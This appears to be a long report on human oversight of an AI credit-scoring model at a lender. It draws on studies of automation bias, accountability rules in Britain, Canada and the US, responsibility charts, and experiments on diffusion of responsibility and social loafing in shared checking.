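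What a system leaves out can also mislead assessors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers who examined 60 cases. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. At the lender, an assessor who sees the warning "insufficient income" might overlook an error in the fixed costs, because nothing on the screen points to it.

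Training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult a chatbot's suggestions on six cases. Doctors who were given suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those given sound suggestions. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

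Some researchers think that experiments exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found signs of it in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their own job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

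Courts provide some evidence from real decisions. According to *Man and machine* (2026), the available studies do not suggest that judges rely too much on risk scores, and the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, found that the scores had no effect on the main outcomes. These findings are reassuring about automation bias, but they may mean only that the judges paid little attention to the scores.

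The evidence shows that competent, trained people sometimes accept wrong recommendations, but it does not support a single figure for how often a loan assessor will do so. Missing one error in a plausible file is, on its own, weak evidence of carelessness, but an assessor who never opens the payslips is careless even if every decision turns out to be right.

### What a person adds when the model is usually right

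In a trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the most rigorous of its kind, 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Its successors are more capable, so it is reasonable to ask why anyone should let a less accurate person overrule a more accurate system.

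Overrides reduce errors only when assessors overturn more wrong refusals than correct ones. Suppose 15 of the lender's 300 daily recommended refusals are wrong. If the assessors overturn ten of these and six of the 285 correct refusals, there are 11 wrong decisions a day instead of 15. If they overturn 12 correct refusals, there are 17, and the lender would have made fewer mistakes without them. They break even at ten, or about 3.5% of the correct refusals. An assessor who overrides on a hunch can therefore easily do more harm than good, though a wrongful refusal and a bad loan may not be equally serious.

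Sending people only the cases the AI is unsure about does not solve the problem by itself. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped them on the questions it had got right but did not meaningfully help on the others, where they mostly adopted its mistakes. The researchers also tried dividing the questions into smaller tasks, which people completed without seeing the AI's answers. This avoided the overreliance, but people did only about as well as they had without help.

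People and AI do work well together in some settings. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI-supported breast screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The review suggests AI helps most when it points to something a person can quickly check, such as a spot on an image. Checking a complete diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. This explanation is untested, but it fits the lender's case, in which an assessor can check a listed source of income against a payslip in a minute.

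The assessor's best reason to overrule an accurate model is therefore a fact that the model lacked or had wrong. The model may better estimate the risk of lending to people who earn €1,900, but the assessor may know that this applicant earns €2,600. When the assessor and the model have the same facts and still disagree, the assessor should be slower to override and should explain the decision more fully. The lender cannot forbid such overrides, because an assessor who may correct facts but not weigh them has too little influence on the decision. The lender also should not judge assessors by how often they agree with the model, since that would reward them for adding nothing.

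An assessor can listen to an applicant and explain a refusal in terms the applicant can dispute. These are good reasons to involve a person, but they do not justify claiming that the person makes decisions more accurate.

Assessors may also lose the skill they need. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and after the change and had no control group, so something else may have caused the decline. The result is still a good reason to follow the EDPS's recommendation to test periodically how operators decide without the system.

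### When another AI tool summarises the file

A self-employed applicant's file may contain 60 pages of bank statements and invoices. An assessor with 16 minutes will be tempted to let an AI tool summarise it. The assessor would then be checking one AI system's recommendation using information another AI system selected.

Research on related tasks suggests caution. *AI Knows Best?*, the study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasons from the AI made people significantly more likely to accept its wrong suggestions, while highlighting passages in the original text had no notable effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Omissions from a summary are particularly hard to catch because the assessor would have to read the whole file to find them. If the tool reads the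 same faulty bank data as the model, it will also repeat the income of €1,900 and appear to confirm it.

If the lender provides the tool, the designers should answer for testing what it leaves out and for telling assessors about its weaknesses. The assessor should answer for checking the facts the decision depends on, here income and fixed costs, against the original documents. It would be unfair to blame the assessor for missing a line on page 43 that the summary omitted and nothing else pointed to. An assessor who reads only the summary and the model's score is unlikely to meet the AP's expectation that assessors consider all relevant data, so the lender should not count the result as a human decision.

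An assessor who uploads the file to a chatbot without permission has to answer for that choice, and may have disclosed the applicant's data unlawfully. But if managers know that nobody can read the files in time without such a tool, they have in effect made it part of the process and should answer for it as designers. The lender can avoid much of the uncertainty by deciding which tools assessors may use and recording each use in the case log.

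AI can also help assessors be more critical. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors, the same proportion as in the trial with 44 doctors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light showing how reliable three other language models rated each piece of advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. For the lender, a tool that marks the pages where declared and recorded income differ is probably safer than one that describes the file's contents.

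### Explanations, consequences and punishment

There are good reasons to hold assessors personally accountable. Applicants depend on assessors to read their files carefully, and assessors have little reason to do so if their lender treats careful and careless work the same. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must explain their conduct will pay closer attention and inform themselves better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things.

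Professionals already work under such expectations. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. A loan assessor usually has no comparable regulator, so the lender has to write its own standard of care. That standard could require assessors to open the documents behind every decisive figure, ask about gaps that could change the result, and give a reason specific to the applicant.

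The main argument against personal accountability is that frightened assessors stop overriding the model, as happened in the Polish employment offices. Sterz and colleagues point out that assessors who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if they think they cannot explain their disagreement well. Checks on the assessors' work can also have this effect, according to the AP, which advises organisations to be careful about how they monitor staff and how they tell them about it.

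The evidence available to a lender is biased against overrides. If an assessor overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender can trace the bad loan to the assessor, but if an assessor wrongly confirms a refusal, the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. A lender that judged assessors by results would therefore punish wrong overrides and overlook most wrong confirmations, and assessors would soon learn that it is safer for them to confirm refusals.

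The AP takes a middle position, in which organisations should not punish assessors for mistakes but incorrect decisions may still have consequences. The lender can apply this by separating explanations from punishment. Every assessor should be able to explain any decision, whether it confirmed or overrode the model. If an assessor read a payslip carefully but mistook gross pay for net, the lender should explain the mistake, and if it keeps happening, provide training or move the assessor to other work. The assessor may dislike these consequences, but they are meant to protect future applicants.

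The lender should discipline assessors only for things they chose to do when they had the power and information to do otherwise, such as confirming files without opening them, inventing reasons or refusing people because of their nationality. A well-reasoned override should not count against the assessor even if the borrower later defaults. Assessors need to know this standard before an error occurs. The EDPS recommends that the task description explicitly mention the possibility of overriding the system, and the lender could set out the grounds for discipline in the same document.

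The lender's performance targets have to follow the same rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against productivity measures that make overriding the automated decision bad for an assessor's career. An assessor who spends half an hour obtaining a missing payslip should not get a worse appraisal than a colleague who confirmed two refusals in that time.

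## Naming one accountable owner and writing the division down

The lender's designers worked out that careful reviews would take 15 assessors, but the lender employed ten. The designers had no money to hire anyone, and the assessors' manager could rearrange shifts but could not change the cut-off for refusals. The shortfall would have remained even if both had done their own jobs perfectly. Ending it meant hiring five more assessors, accepting riskier loans or making applicants wait, and only someone with authority over both design and assessment could choose between these options.

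The accountable owner also answers for whatever the job descriptions leave out. When second incomes went missing at the lender, the designers and the assessors could each truthfully say that looking for such changes was not their job. The owner cannot say that, so they have a good reason to look for gaps before one harms an applicant.

### What the owner must control

The owner needs the power to hire assessors or reduce their caseload, to reject a cut-off or a screen, and to stop the model without asking anyone who would lose money if it stopped. A simple test is to ask who could refuse the owner's request for five more assessors. If the sales director could, the sales director is making the decision and should be accountable for it.

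In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An accountable owner without a budget would be just as powerless and would probably also be blamed.

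Owners also have to hear about problems and understand them. ICO's *Human review*, guidance for organisations that use AI, recommends that reviewers be able to influence senior decisions and that job descriptions show whom they report to. The EDPS wants organisations to report oversight figures to management regularly and to train top managers in oversight. Respondents to the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consultation wanted training for managers as well as assessors. An owner who has never heard of automation bias may take a low override rate as proof that the model works.

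The obvious candidate for accountable owner at the lender is the head of consumer lending, who pays for the assessors and can decide to refuse fewer people. The head of IT could switch off the model but could not hire assessors. But the head of lending has a personal interest in high volumes and low losses, so someone outside the department has to check the process.

### Whom existing rules name

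British financial regulation puts unusual emphasis on the responsibility of individual managers. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019, a firm's top managers need a regulator's approval before they take up their posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. Larger firms must also keep a map of how these statements fit together, which makes it easier to spot a task that no manager is responsible for. The regime has no special post for AI, but the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, expects banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements to make one senior manager responsible for managing model risk.

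Canada's federal government chooses the owner by rank. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. In its 2023 version, the assistant deputy minister who ran the programme was responsible for the impact assessment, testing, staff training and human intervention, unless the department head named someone else. High-impact systems also needed the department head's approval, and very high-impact ones needed that of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

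The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments, would have required any substitute to be a "senior official" who would both complete and approve the impact assessment. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The assessment is a questionnaire that asks for the assistant deputy minister's name and an account of who answers for the system within the department, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Departments must publish the final results, so outsiders can notice a vague answer.

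In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, told each American federal agency to have a chief AI officer. Its memorandum also set minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight, for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The chief AI officer may waive one of these practices for a particular system, but must justify the waiver in writing and report it to the budget office.

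The Canadian official runs the programme and can usually influence how many people work on it. The American officer probably knows more about AI, but may have no say over staffing in a benefits office with overworked reviewers. The Canadian choice is better for the lender, because most of the problems with its human check concerned caseloads, cut-offs and authority. The head of lending has a budget that a specialist lacks, and can ask a specialist for advice about the software.

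### What happens when an owner fails

When a British financial firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the senior manager responsible for that area if it shows that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new IT platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main IT supplier properly.

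Such fines are rare, but two features of the British system would be useful elsewhere. Managers can still be held accountable after they resign, whereas some of the officials behind Robodebt escaped accountability by resigning. Managers are also judged on whether they took reasonable steps, so an owner who asked about assessors' workloads and acted on the answer has a defence even if some errors got through. But this test encourages managers to collect paperwork to protect themselves. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to make the regime less burdensome.

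A Canadian official who ignores the directive faces less certain consequences. The 2023 text referred to a general compliance framework with measures against institutions and individuals, but the 2024 draft deleted that section. Mabkhout (2026) explains in *Directive* that breaching such internal government rules leads to administrative sanctions, not judicial ones, and that the rules give outsiders no rights. Someone refused a benefit can still ask a court to review that decision.

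Canadian officials had also considered a more direct way to commit the owner. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended that the assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming that the department complied. Its proposed wording for the directive was milder, and required the official to approve a summary of how the system was fair, effective and transparent and met the requirements. The official would still have to do this before the system went into use, when it is easier to ask awkward questions.

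The main sanction in the American memorandum is that an agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver. This does little to punish a negligent chief AI officer, but it may help the people affected more than a fine imposed five years later. The lender could adopt a similar rule and keep refusals on hold until the assessors have had time to review them. The owner would then feel the effects of understaffing within days.

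### Separating the people who build, use and check a model

Banks usually have different people develop a model, use it and validate it (test whether it works as intended). On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance behind this practice, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

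The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed. Expertise and independence are hard to combine, since the people who know a model best are usually those who built it. The regulators warn that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives, but they do not require separate departments. In their view, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous it is, not on how the organisation is structured.

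The guidance now has less force. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsound practices. They expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The new version omits the 2011 section on the duties of the board and senior management, but it does advise banks to specify which individuals are responsible for key activities from development to monitoring.

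The guidance also defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial consequences. A wrongful refusal loses the lender some interest, but it may leave the applicant without a car they need for work. A checker who looked only for financial risk could approve a model that treats applicants badly. Because the guidance is about models, it also does not cover whether the people reviewing a model's output can catch its errors, so the lender's independent checker has to examine that too.

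Assessors should still be able to contribute to the design when responsibilities are divided. The Federal Reserve notes that the people who use a model can supply practical insight, and that managers may question the model's methods when the results surprise them. An assessor at the lender may know that second jobs often show up only on payslips. Giving this advice does not make the assessor answerable for the model, but the designers should record what they did with it.

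The conflict arises when people check their own work. A designer who chose the cut-off will tend to think that an applicant just below it deserved a refusal. Designers could still review files for half a day a month to learn what the screen is like to use in the fifth hour of a shift. Someone else should then examine their decisions, and the lender should not cite those decisions as evidence that the design works. An assessor who helped to design the screen should not run the trial of whether it helps colleagues catch errors.

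### A responsibility chart for the lender

The chart below divides ten tasks among five parties. "Answers" marks the one party accountable for a task, and "does" marks those who carry it out. The others must consult a party marked "advises" before acting. A party marked "checks" examines the work independently, and one marked "told" must hear the result. The owner answers to the board and the regulator for the whole process, so any other party accountable for a task answers to the owner.

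| Task | Owner | Designers | Assessors | Assessors' manager | Independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to automate | answers | do | advise | advises | checks |
| Thresholds | answers | do | advise | advises | checks |
| Interface | told | do, answer | advise | advises | checks |
| Staffing | answers | estimate workload | advise | hires, plans shifts | checks |
| Training | told | do, answer | advise | frees up time | checks |
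| Individual decision | – | – | do, answer | advises | checks samples |
| Pattern reports | told | investigate | report | answers | checks |
| Stopping the system | answers, restarts | can stop | can stop | can stop | can stop |
| Changes | told | do, answer | advise | advises | checks |
| Complaints | told | told | review again | answers | checks |

The real document should replace the column headings with names, deputies and starting dates. A group cannot explain itself to a board, so the lender has to name one lead designer. The assessor who made an individual decision answers for it. The dates matter because an applicant may complain three months after a refusal, when somebody else has the job. The owner answers for thresholds because they determine how many people the lender refuses, which makes setting them a business and moral decision as well as a technical one.

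"Changes" covers the data feed, the screen and how staff use the system, as well as the model itself. The EDPS recommends reviewing the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, because the assessors' training may be out of date. A new use can also change an organisation's legal role. The Dutch government guidance *Veelgestelde vragen Generatieve AI compliance* (van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues) states that an organisation may count as the provider of a general AI system under the AI Act if its staff use the system for a high-risk purpose, such as judging job candidates.

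Individual decisions are difficult to assign because a named assessor could be blamed for everyone else's mistakes. An assessor who lacks the time, information or authority to decide should mark the case "not reviewed", and the manager must then find the time or the missing document, or take the problem to the owner. The manager may advise an assessor but may not dictate the result. A manager who insists on a refusal has made the decision and should sign it. The owner, here the head of lending, has no part in individual cases, because an owner who could reverse them might do favours or pressure assessors.

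When assessors notice something odd, they send a pattern report to the designers, who investigate it. In the chart, the assessors' manager is accountable for getting every report to a designer and getting a reply. If the designers were accountable for this, they would be deciding how seriously to take criticism of their own work, and if the checker were, nobody independent would be left to notice an ignored report. Managers under pressure to clear the queue may prefer not to hear about problems, so the checker needs direct access to the log of reports.

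The person most likely to see that the system needs to be stopped has the least standing to stop it. The "stop-the-line" authority that the EDPS recommends addresses this. In the chart, anyone can stop the model, but only the owner can restart it. Otherwise, the lead designer could switch it back on minutes later. The owner should also have to give a written reason for restarting it.

Stopping the model also delays decisions. Suppose the lender receives 900 applications a day and an assessor needs 30 minutes to decide one without the model. Its 15 assessors have 90 hours a day between them, enough for 180 decisions, so the backlog would grow by 720 applications a day. After three days, 2,160 people would be waiting. Few assessors would dare to cause that, even if the chart allowed it.

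The ICO suggests having a fallback and agreeing beforehand how long to use it while developers fix the problem. The lender could hold only the refusals for insufficient income and carry on with the rest, or hire temporary staff. The owner has to arrange and pay for the fallback before launch, because without one the power to stop the system is mostly unusable.

### What such charts miss

These charts are often called RACI charts, after the words responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Critics often complain that people confuse the first two and still do not know who decides. Consultants at McKinsey made this criticism in 2022 and proposed labels that start by naming the decider. Plain verbs help a little, but no set of labels will settle a dispute between two managers who both want control, or who both want to avoid it.

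A chart also covers only the tasks that somebody thought to list. If the lender had drawn one before launch with a row for "model changes", staff might still have missed the bank data supplier's new file format, because the model had not changed. Staff can also use a chart as an excuse by pointing out that a problem is not in their row. A chart cannot replace an owner, because the owner's duty to answer for the whole remedies both problems.

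If five advisers must comment on every change to the screen, the designers may stop making small improvements or avoid consultation by calling them something else. To prevent this, the lender could limit consultation to changes that affect what assessors see, which cases they get or how they can respond.

The lender can test its chart against an error that has already happened. It could separately ask the designers, the manager and a few assessors who would receive the supplier's email about a new file format, who would measure the new format's effect on refusals, and who could stop the model. If they give different names, the chart does not describe how the lender works. The exercise takes less than an hour, and the lender should repeat it whenever someone in the chart changes jobs.

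### Small organisations

A housing association with 12 employees cannot put a different person in each of the five columns. Its director can be the owner, and one housing officer may both set up the review of applications and carry out most of the reviews. The association then still needs an independent checker. It could pay an outside auditor for one day a quarter, ask a board member with relevant experience, or exchange checkers with a neighbouring association, with proper arrangements for sharing personal data.

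The Federal Reserve's guidance supports this kind of scaling, since it allows simpler banks to manage their models less rigorously and accepts checks by outside parties. But a small organisation should not drop the check to save effort, because it can treat people just as unfairly as a large one. If the association cannot find anyone to examine its process, it should leave the decisions to people and use software only for work such as scheduling viewings.

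The housing officer can reduce the conflict by writing down the grounds for overriding the software before seeing any applications. This makes it harder to adjust the grounds to suit a particular applicant, but it doesn't correct grounds that were unsuitable to begin with. The director should therefore read a few files each month, including some in which the officer agreed with the software.

### The data protection officer

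Making the data protection officer the accountable owner because they already know the law would undermine their legal role, which is to advise and monitor. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that an officer has a conflict of interest if their other tasks involve deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data. An owner who approves the cut-off and the data behind it makes those decisions. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined a company €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit.

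The data protection officer is well suited to work alongside the independent checker. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested that these officers could help supervise human intervention internally. The GDPR protects them against instructions about how to do their work and against dismissal for doing it, protections few other employees have. But many officers are lawyers and may be unable to tell whether a model's error rate has risen, so the lender will also need a checker who understands statistics. If the owner rejects the officer's advice, the owner should write down why.

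### Institutionalised distrust

A single accountable owner may be incompetent or have reasons to hide a problem. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes designing human oversight on the assumption that any overseer might fail in these ways. He calls this "institutionalised distrust" and takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its institutions do not rely on trust. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all guard against officials abusing their positions.

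Laux distinguishes overseers whose judgement helps determine a decision, such as the lender's assessors, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as auditors. He sees two main dangers for both, namely that they lack competence and that they have the wrong incentives. He derives six principles to deal with these:

- justification: the organisation gives reasons for its form of oversight and tests whether the overseers can do the job
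- periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they do not go easy on a client to win the next contract
- collective decisions: several people decide, so that one person's bad motives or errors matter less
- limited competence of institutions: no overseer has unlimited powers, and different overseers keep one another in check
- justiciability and accountability: people affected by a decision can appeal or go to court
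- transparency: the organisation discloses how its oversight works, and how well, in terms that ordinary people can follow.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who has to leave after two years takes their knowledge of the lender's model with them, so rotation may make the checks more honest but less expert. Laux recommends combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Groups can also make their members' errors worse instead of cancelling them out. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence, and he wrote them mainly for public institutions.

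Redress through the courts is weaker than Laux hoped. He expected a proposed EU directive on AI liability to be very important, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025 and plans no successor, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). An applicant can still claim compensation under the GDPR or national law, but without the help with evidence that the directive would have provided, so the lender's own complaints procedure matters more.

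Even under Laux's principles, spreading power can leave no one clearly responsible. If a committee sets the cut-off, a rotating auditor approves it and a panel hears appeals, a wrongly refused applicant may again face this problem of many hands. Relying on one owner makes responsibility clearer, but that person may still fail to act. In the Robodebt case, a clearer title would probably not have made the department head speak up.

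Laux argues from democratic theory and offers no trials comparing his principles with a single owner. The lender can use both by making one person answer for the process while still distrusting that person. The owner would have to justify the cut-off in writing and publish how many planted errors the assessors catch. The board would appoint the independent checker for a fixed term of perhaps three years. The checker would send each report to the board and the owner at the same time, and the owner could not edit the reports or end the checker's term early.

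## When several assessors share a decision

After the complaints about missing second incomes, a manager at the lender might propose having two assessors review every file. Reviewing the lender's 330 daily cases once takes 88 hours and 15 assessors, so two full reviews of each case would take 176 hours and 30 assessors. The number of additional errors caught depends on how the lender combines the two reviews, and under some arrangements it may be close to zero.

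### Four ways to share a decision

In the simplest arrangement, one assessor decides and a colleague confirms or challenges the decision. The EDPS calls this the sequential form of the "four-eyes principle" and thinks it suits decisions that leave time for reflection, such as high-stakes administrative ones. The colleague can question the first assessor's reasons, which also makes the arrangement useful for training. But a colleague who sees a finished decision can easily approve it without repeating the assessment.

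Two assessors can instead judge the same file without knowing each other's answer. The EDPS calls this the parallel form and gives medical diagnosis and air traffic control as examples. It suits decisions where a first opinion could easily sway the second, but it requires two full reviews and someone to settle disagreements. The second assessor could open the file a day later, as long as the first verdict stays hidden, although the EDPS describes the two as working at the same time.

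When a decision needs more knowledge than one person has, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who decide about the applicant work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. At the lender, an assessor might know how fruit pickers earn their living, while an analyst knows that the model's training data included very few of them. The AP also uses the term when different people check the data, the intermediate results and the final output. In either case each member may assume that a colleague has covered the rest, so one of them has to sign the final decision.

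Finally, an assessor can pass a difficult case to someone more senior. This suits rare and unclear cases and needs few extra resources, because most cases are never passed on. It offers no protection when the first assessor is confidently wrong, since that assessor sees no reason to ask.

### The arithmetic of a second assessor

Suppose two assessors each catch 60% of wrongful refusals, independently of each other. Out of 100 errors, the first catches 60. The second catches 60% of the remaining 40, or 24, so together they catch 84. A third assessor would bring the total to about 94. In general, if *n* assessors each independently catch a share *p* of the errors, together they catch a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

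Engineers use this formula for backup components such as pumps. It works less well for people, partly because they tend to miss the same things. Suppose 25 of the 100 errors leave no trace in the file, as when the bank data omit a second job and nobody has asked for payslips. An assessor who catches 60 errors then catches 80% of the 75 visible ones. A second assessor with the same rate catches 12 of the 15 that remain, so the pair catches 72 instead of the 84 given by the formula. No number of extra assessors could catch more than 75, so the lender would do better to ask for payslips than to hire a third assessor.

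People also behave differently when they know somebody else is checking. Suppose each assessor relaxes and catches only 37% of the errors they see. Of 100 errors, the first assessor catches 37 and the second catches about 23 of the remaining 63. Together they catch 60, the same number one careful assessor would have caught alone. The lender would be paying twice for the same protection, and its managers would probably believe the protection had improved.

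Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), describe a similar calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan. He assumed that each additional person makes the individuals in a team about 15% less reliable. Teams of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger teams would eventually do worse.

### Where the idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from

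Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people feel less duty to act because others could act too. It differs from the problem of many hands, which is about whom to hold responsible afterwards. After Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964, the press reported that 38 witnesses had failed to help. Later researchers have questioned that account, but it prompted the classic experiment in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), which tested whether people help less when others are present.

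Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about their personal problems. One speaker then seemed to have a severe seizure. All the voices except the participant's were recordings, so the researchers could vary how many other people each participant believed were listening. Of those who thought they were the only one listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. The average response time rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166.

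The formula for a pair of assessors also gives the victim's chances of being helped. With two bystanders who each have a 62% chance of helping, someone helps in about 86% of cases. With five at 31% each, someone helps in about 84%. By the end of the seizure, a victim with five bystanders was about as likely to have received help as a victim with one, but the help came more slowly. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a victim with one bystander had about a 50% chance of having received help, while a victim with five had no chance.

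Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Those who believed that others were listening said this had not affected their actions, though the results show otherwise. The lender's assessors may likewise be sincere but wrong if they say they never rely on a colleague's check.

The experiment was small, with only 13 participants tested in the largest groups and 13 who thought they were alone, but the finding has held up fairly well. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone and less than 53% in groups. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* found the effect for calling the police and helping the victim, but not for the other two ways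 of helping.

The bystander effect disappears or even reverses in violent and dangerous emergencies, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that somebody intervened in nine out of ten. This is consistent with the original experiment, since a crowd may well produce one helper even if each member is less likely to help. But unlike witnesses to a street fight, assessors looking at a doubtful income figure in a lender's office cannot see the applicant's distress, so there is less to stop them from assuming that a colleague will deal with it.

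### Experiments on shared checking

Studies of people who check things together are closer to the lender's situation. They usually test for social loafing, which means making less effort in a team than alone. Schimmel and Daniel, in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, describe a 1974 experiment in which blindfolded people pulled a rope less hard when they believed others were pulling too. They were actually pulling alone, so poor coordination could not explain the difference, and they must have been less motivated.

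Cymek and colleagues had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Half did this alone, and half believed they shared the task with a partner and that only the pair's joint result counted. People working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner checked 85. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked, pairs covered 125 on average, which was not significantly better than one person working alone. If both partners had worked as hard as the people working alone, and chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137.

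The gap also grew during the 48-minute experiment, because people working alone checked slightly more over time while people with partners checked slightly less. A short trial at the lender could therefore make shared review look better than it would after a month.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested the effect of having a robot as the partner. The 42 participants, all students, searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects. The marks were correct and complete for the first 240 images, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of these five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

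The two groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered about the same area and said they had tried equally hard. Cymek and colleagues did not measure attention, but they suspect that people working after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards while paying less attention to what they saw. The robot only appeared to inspect the boards, and five missed defects are few. But the result matters to the lender because its assessors already share the check with a model that is usually right. If they lose concentration in the same way, the case log will still show a normal 16 minutes per file.

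Other experiments found little or no loafing. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched for rare letters hidden in images that resembled mammograms. The first experiment had 60 participants, none of whom saw a partner's results. People in pairs worked as hard as people alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person and slightly more than the 65% predicted for two people working independently.

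In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspector saw the first inspector's marks. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors spent 8.9. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from the second inspectors' time. Pairs again found far more targets than individuals. In the final part, when the first inspector's marks stopped appearing, they found 67% of the targets.

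The evidence from real workplaces is mixed too. Cymek reviews studies of breast screening in which a second radiologist found a few more cancers, found no more cancers, or found more cancers but also raised many false alarms. Nurses who double-checked medicine doses said in interviews that they felt less responsible, skipped the check when busy and deferred to senior colleagues.

Most of the experiments on shared checking come from one research group in Berlin and used students, but the differences between their results form a plausible pattern. People loafed most when they had other tasks to do at the same time, when their partner seemed very reliable and when only the joint result counted. An assessor who answers the phone between files, follows a respected colleague and works towards a team target would meet all three conditions.

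### Hiding the first verdict

The most obvious remedy is to hide the first assessor's verdict from the second. Cymek describes two experiments from 2022 in which people checked the quality of chemicals one after the other. Second checkers who could see the verdicts of a very reliable colleague checked much less than people working alone, while those who could not see them did not reduce their checking.

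It is less clear that hiding the first assessor's verdict from the second helps a pair catch more errors. In Cymek's 2024 study, pairs did about equally well either way, partly because first inspectors who knew a colleague would see their marks seemed to take more care. In a Dutch breast-screening study, pairs of radiologists found slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms when the second did not know the first one's conclusion.

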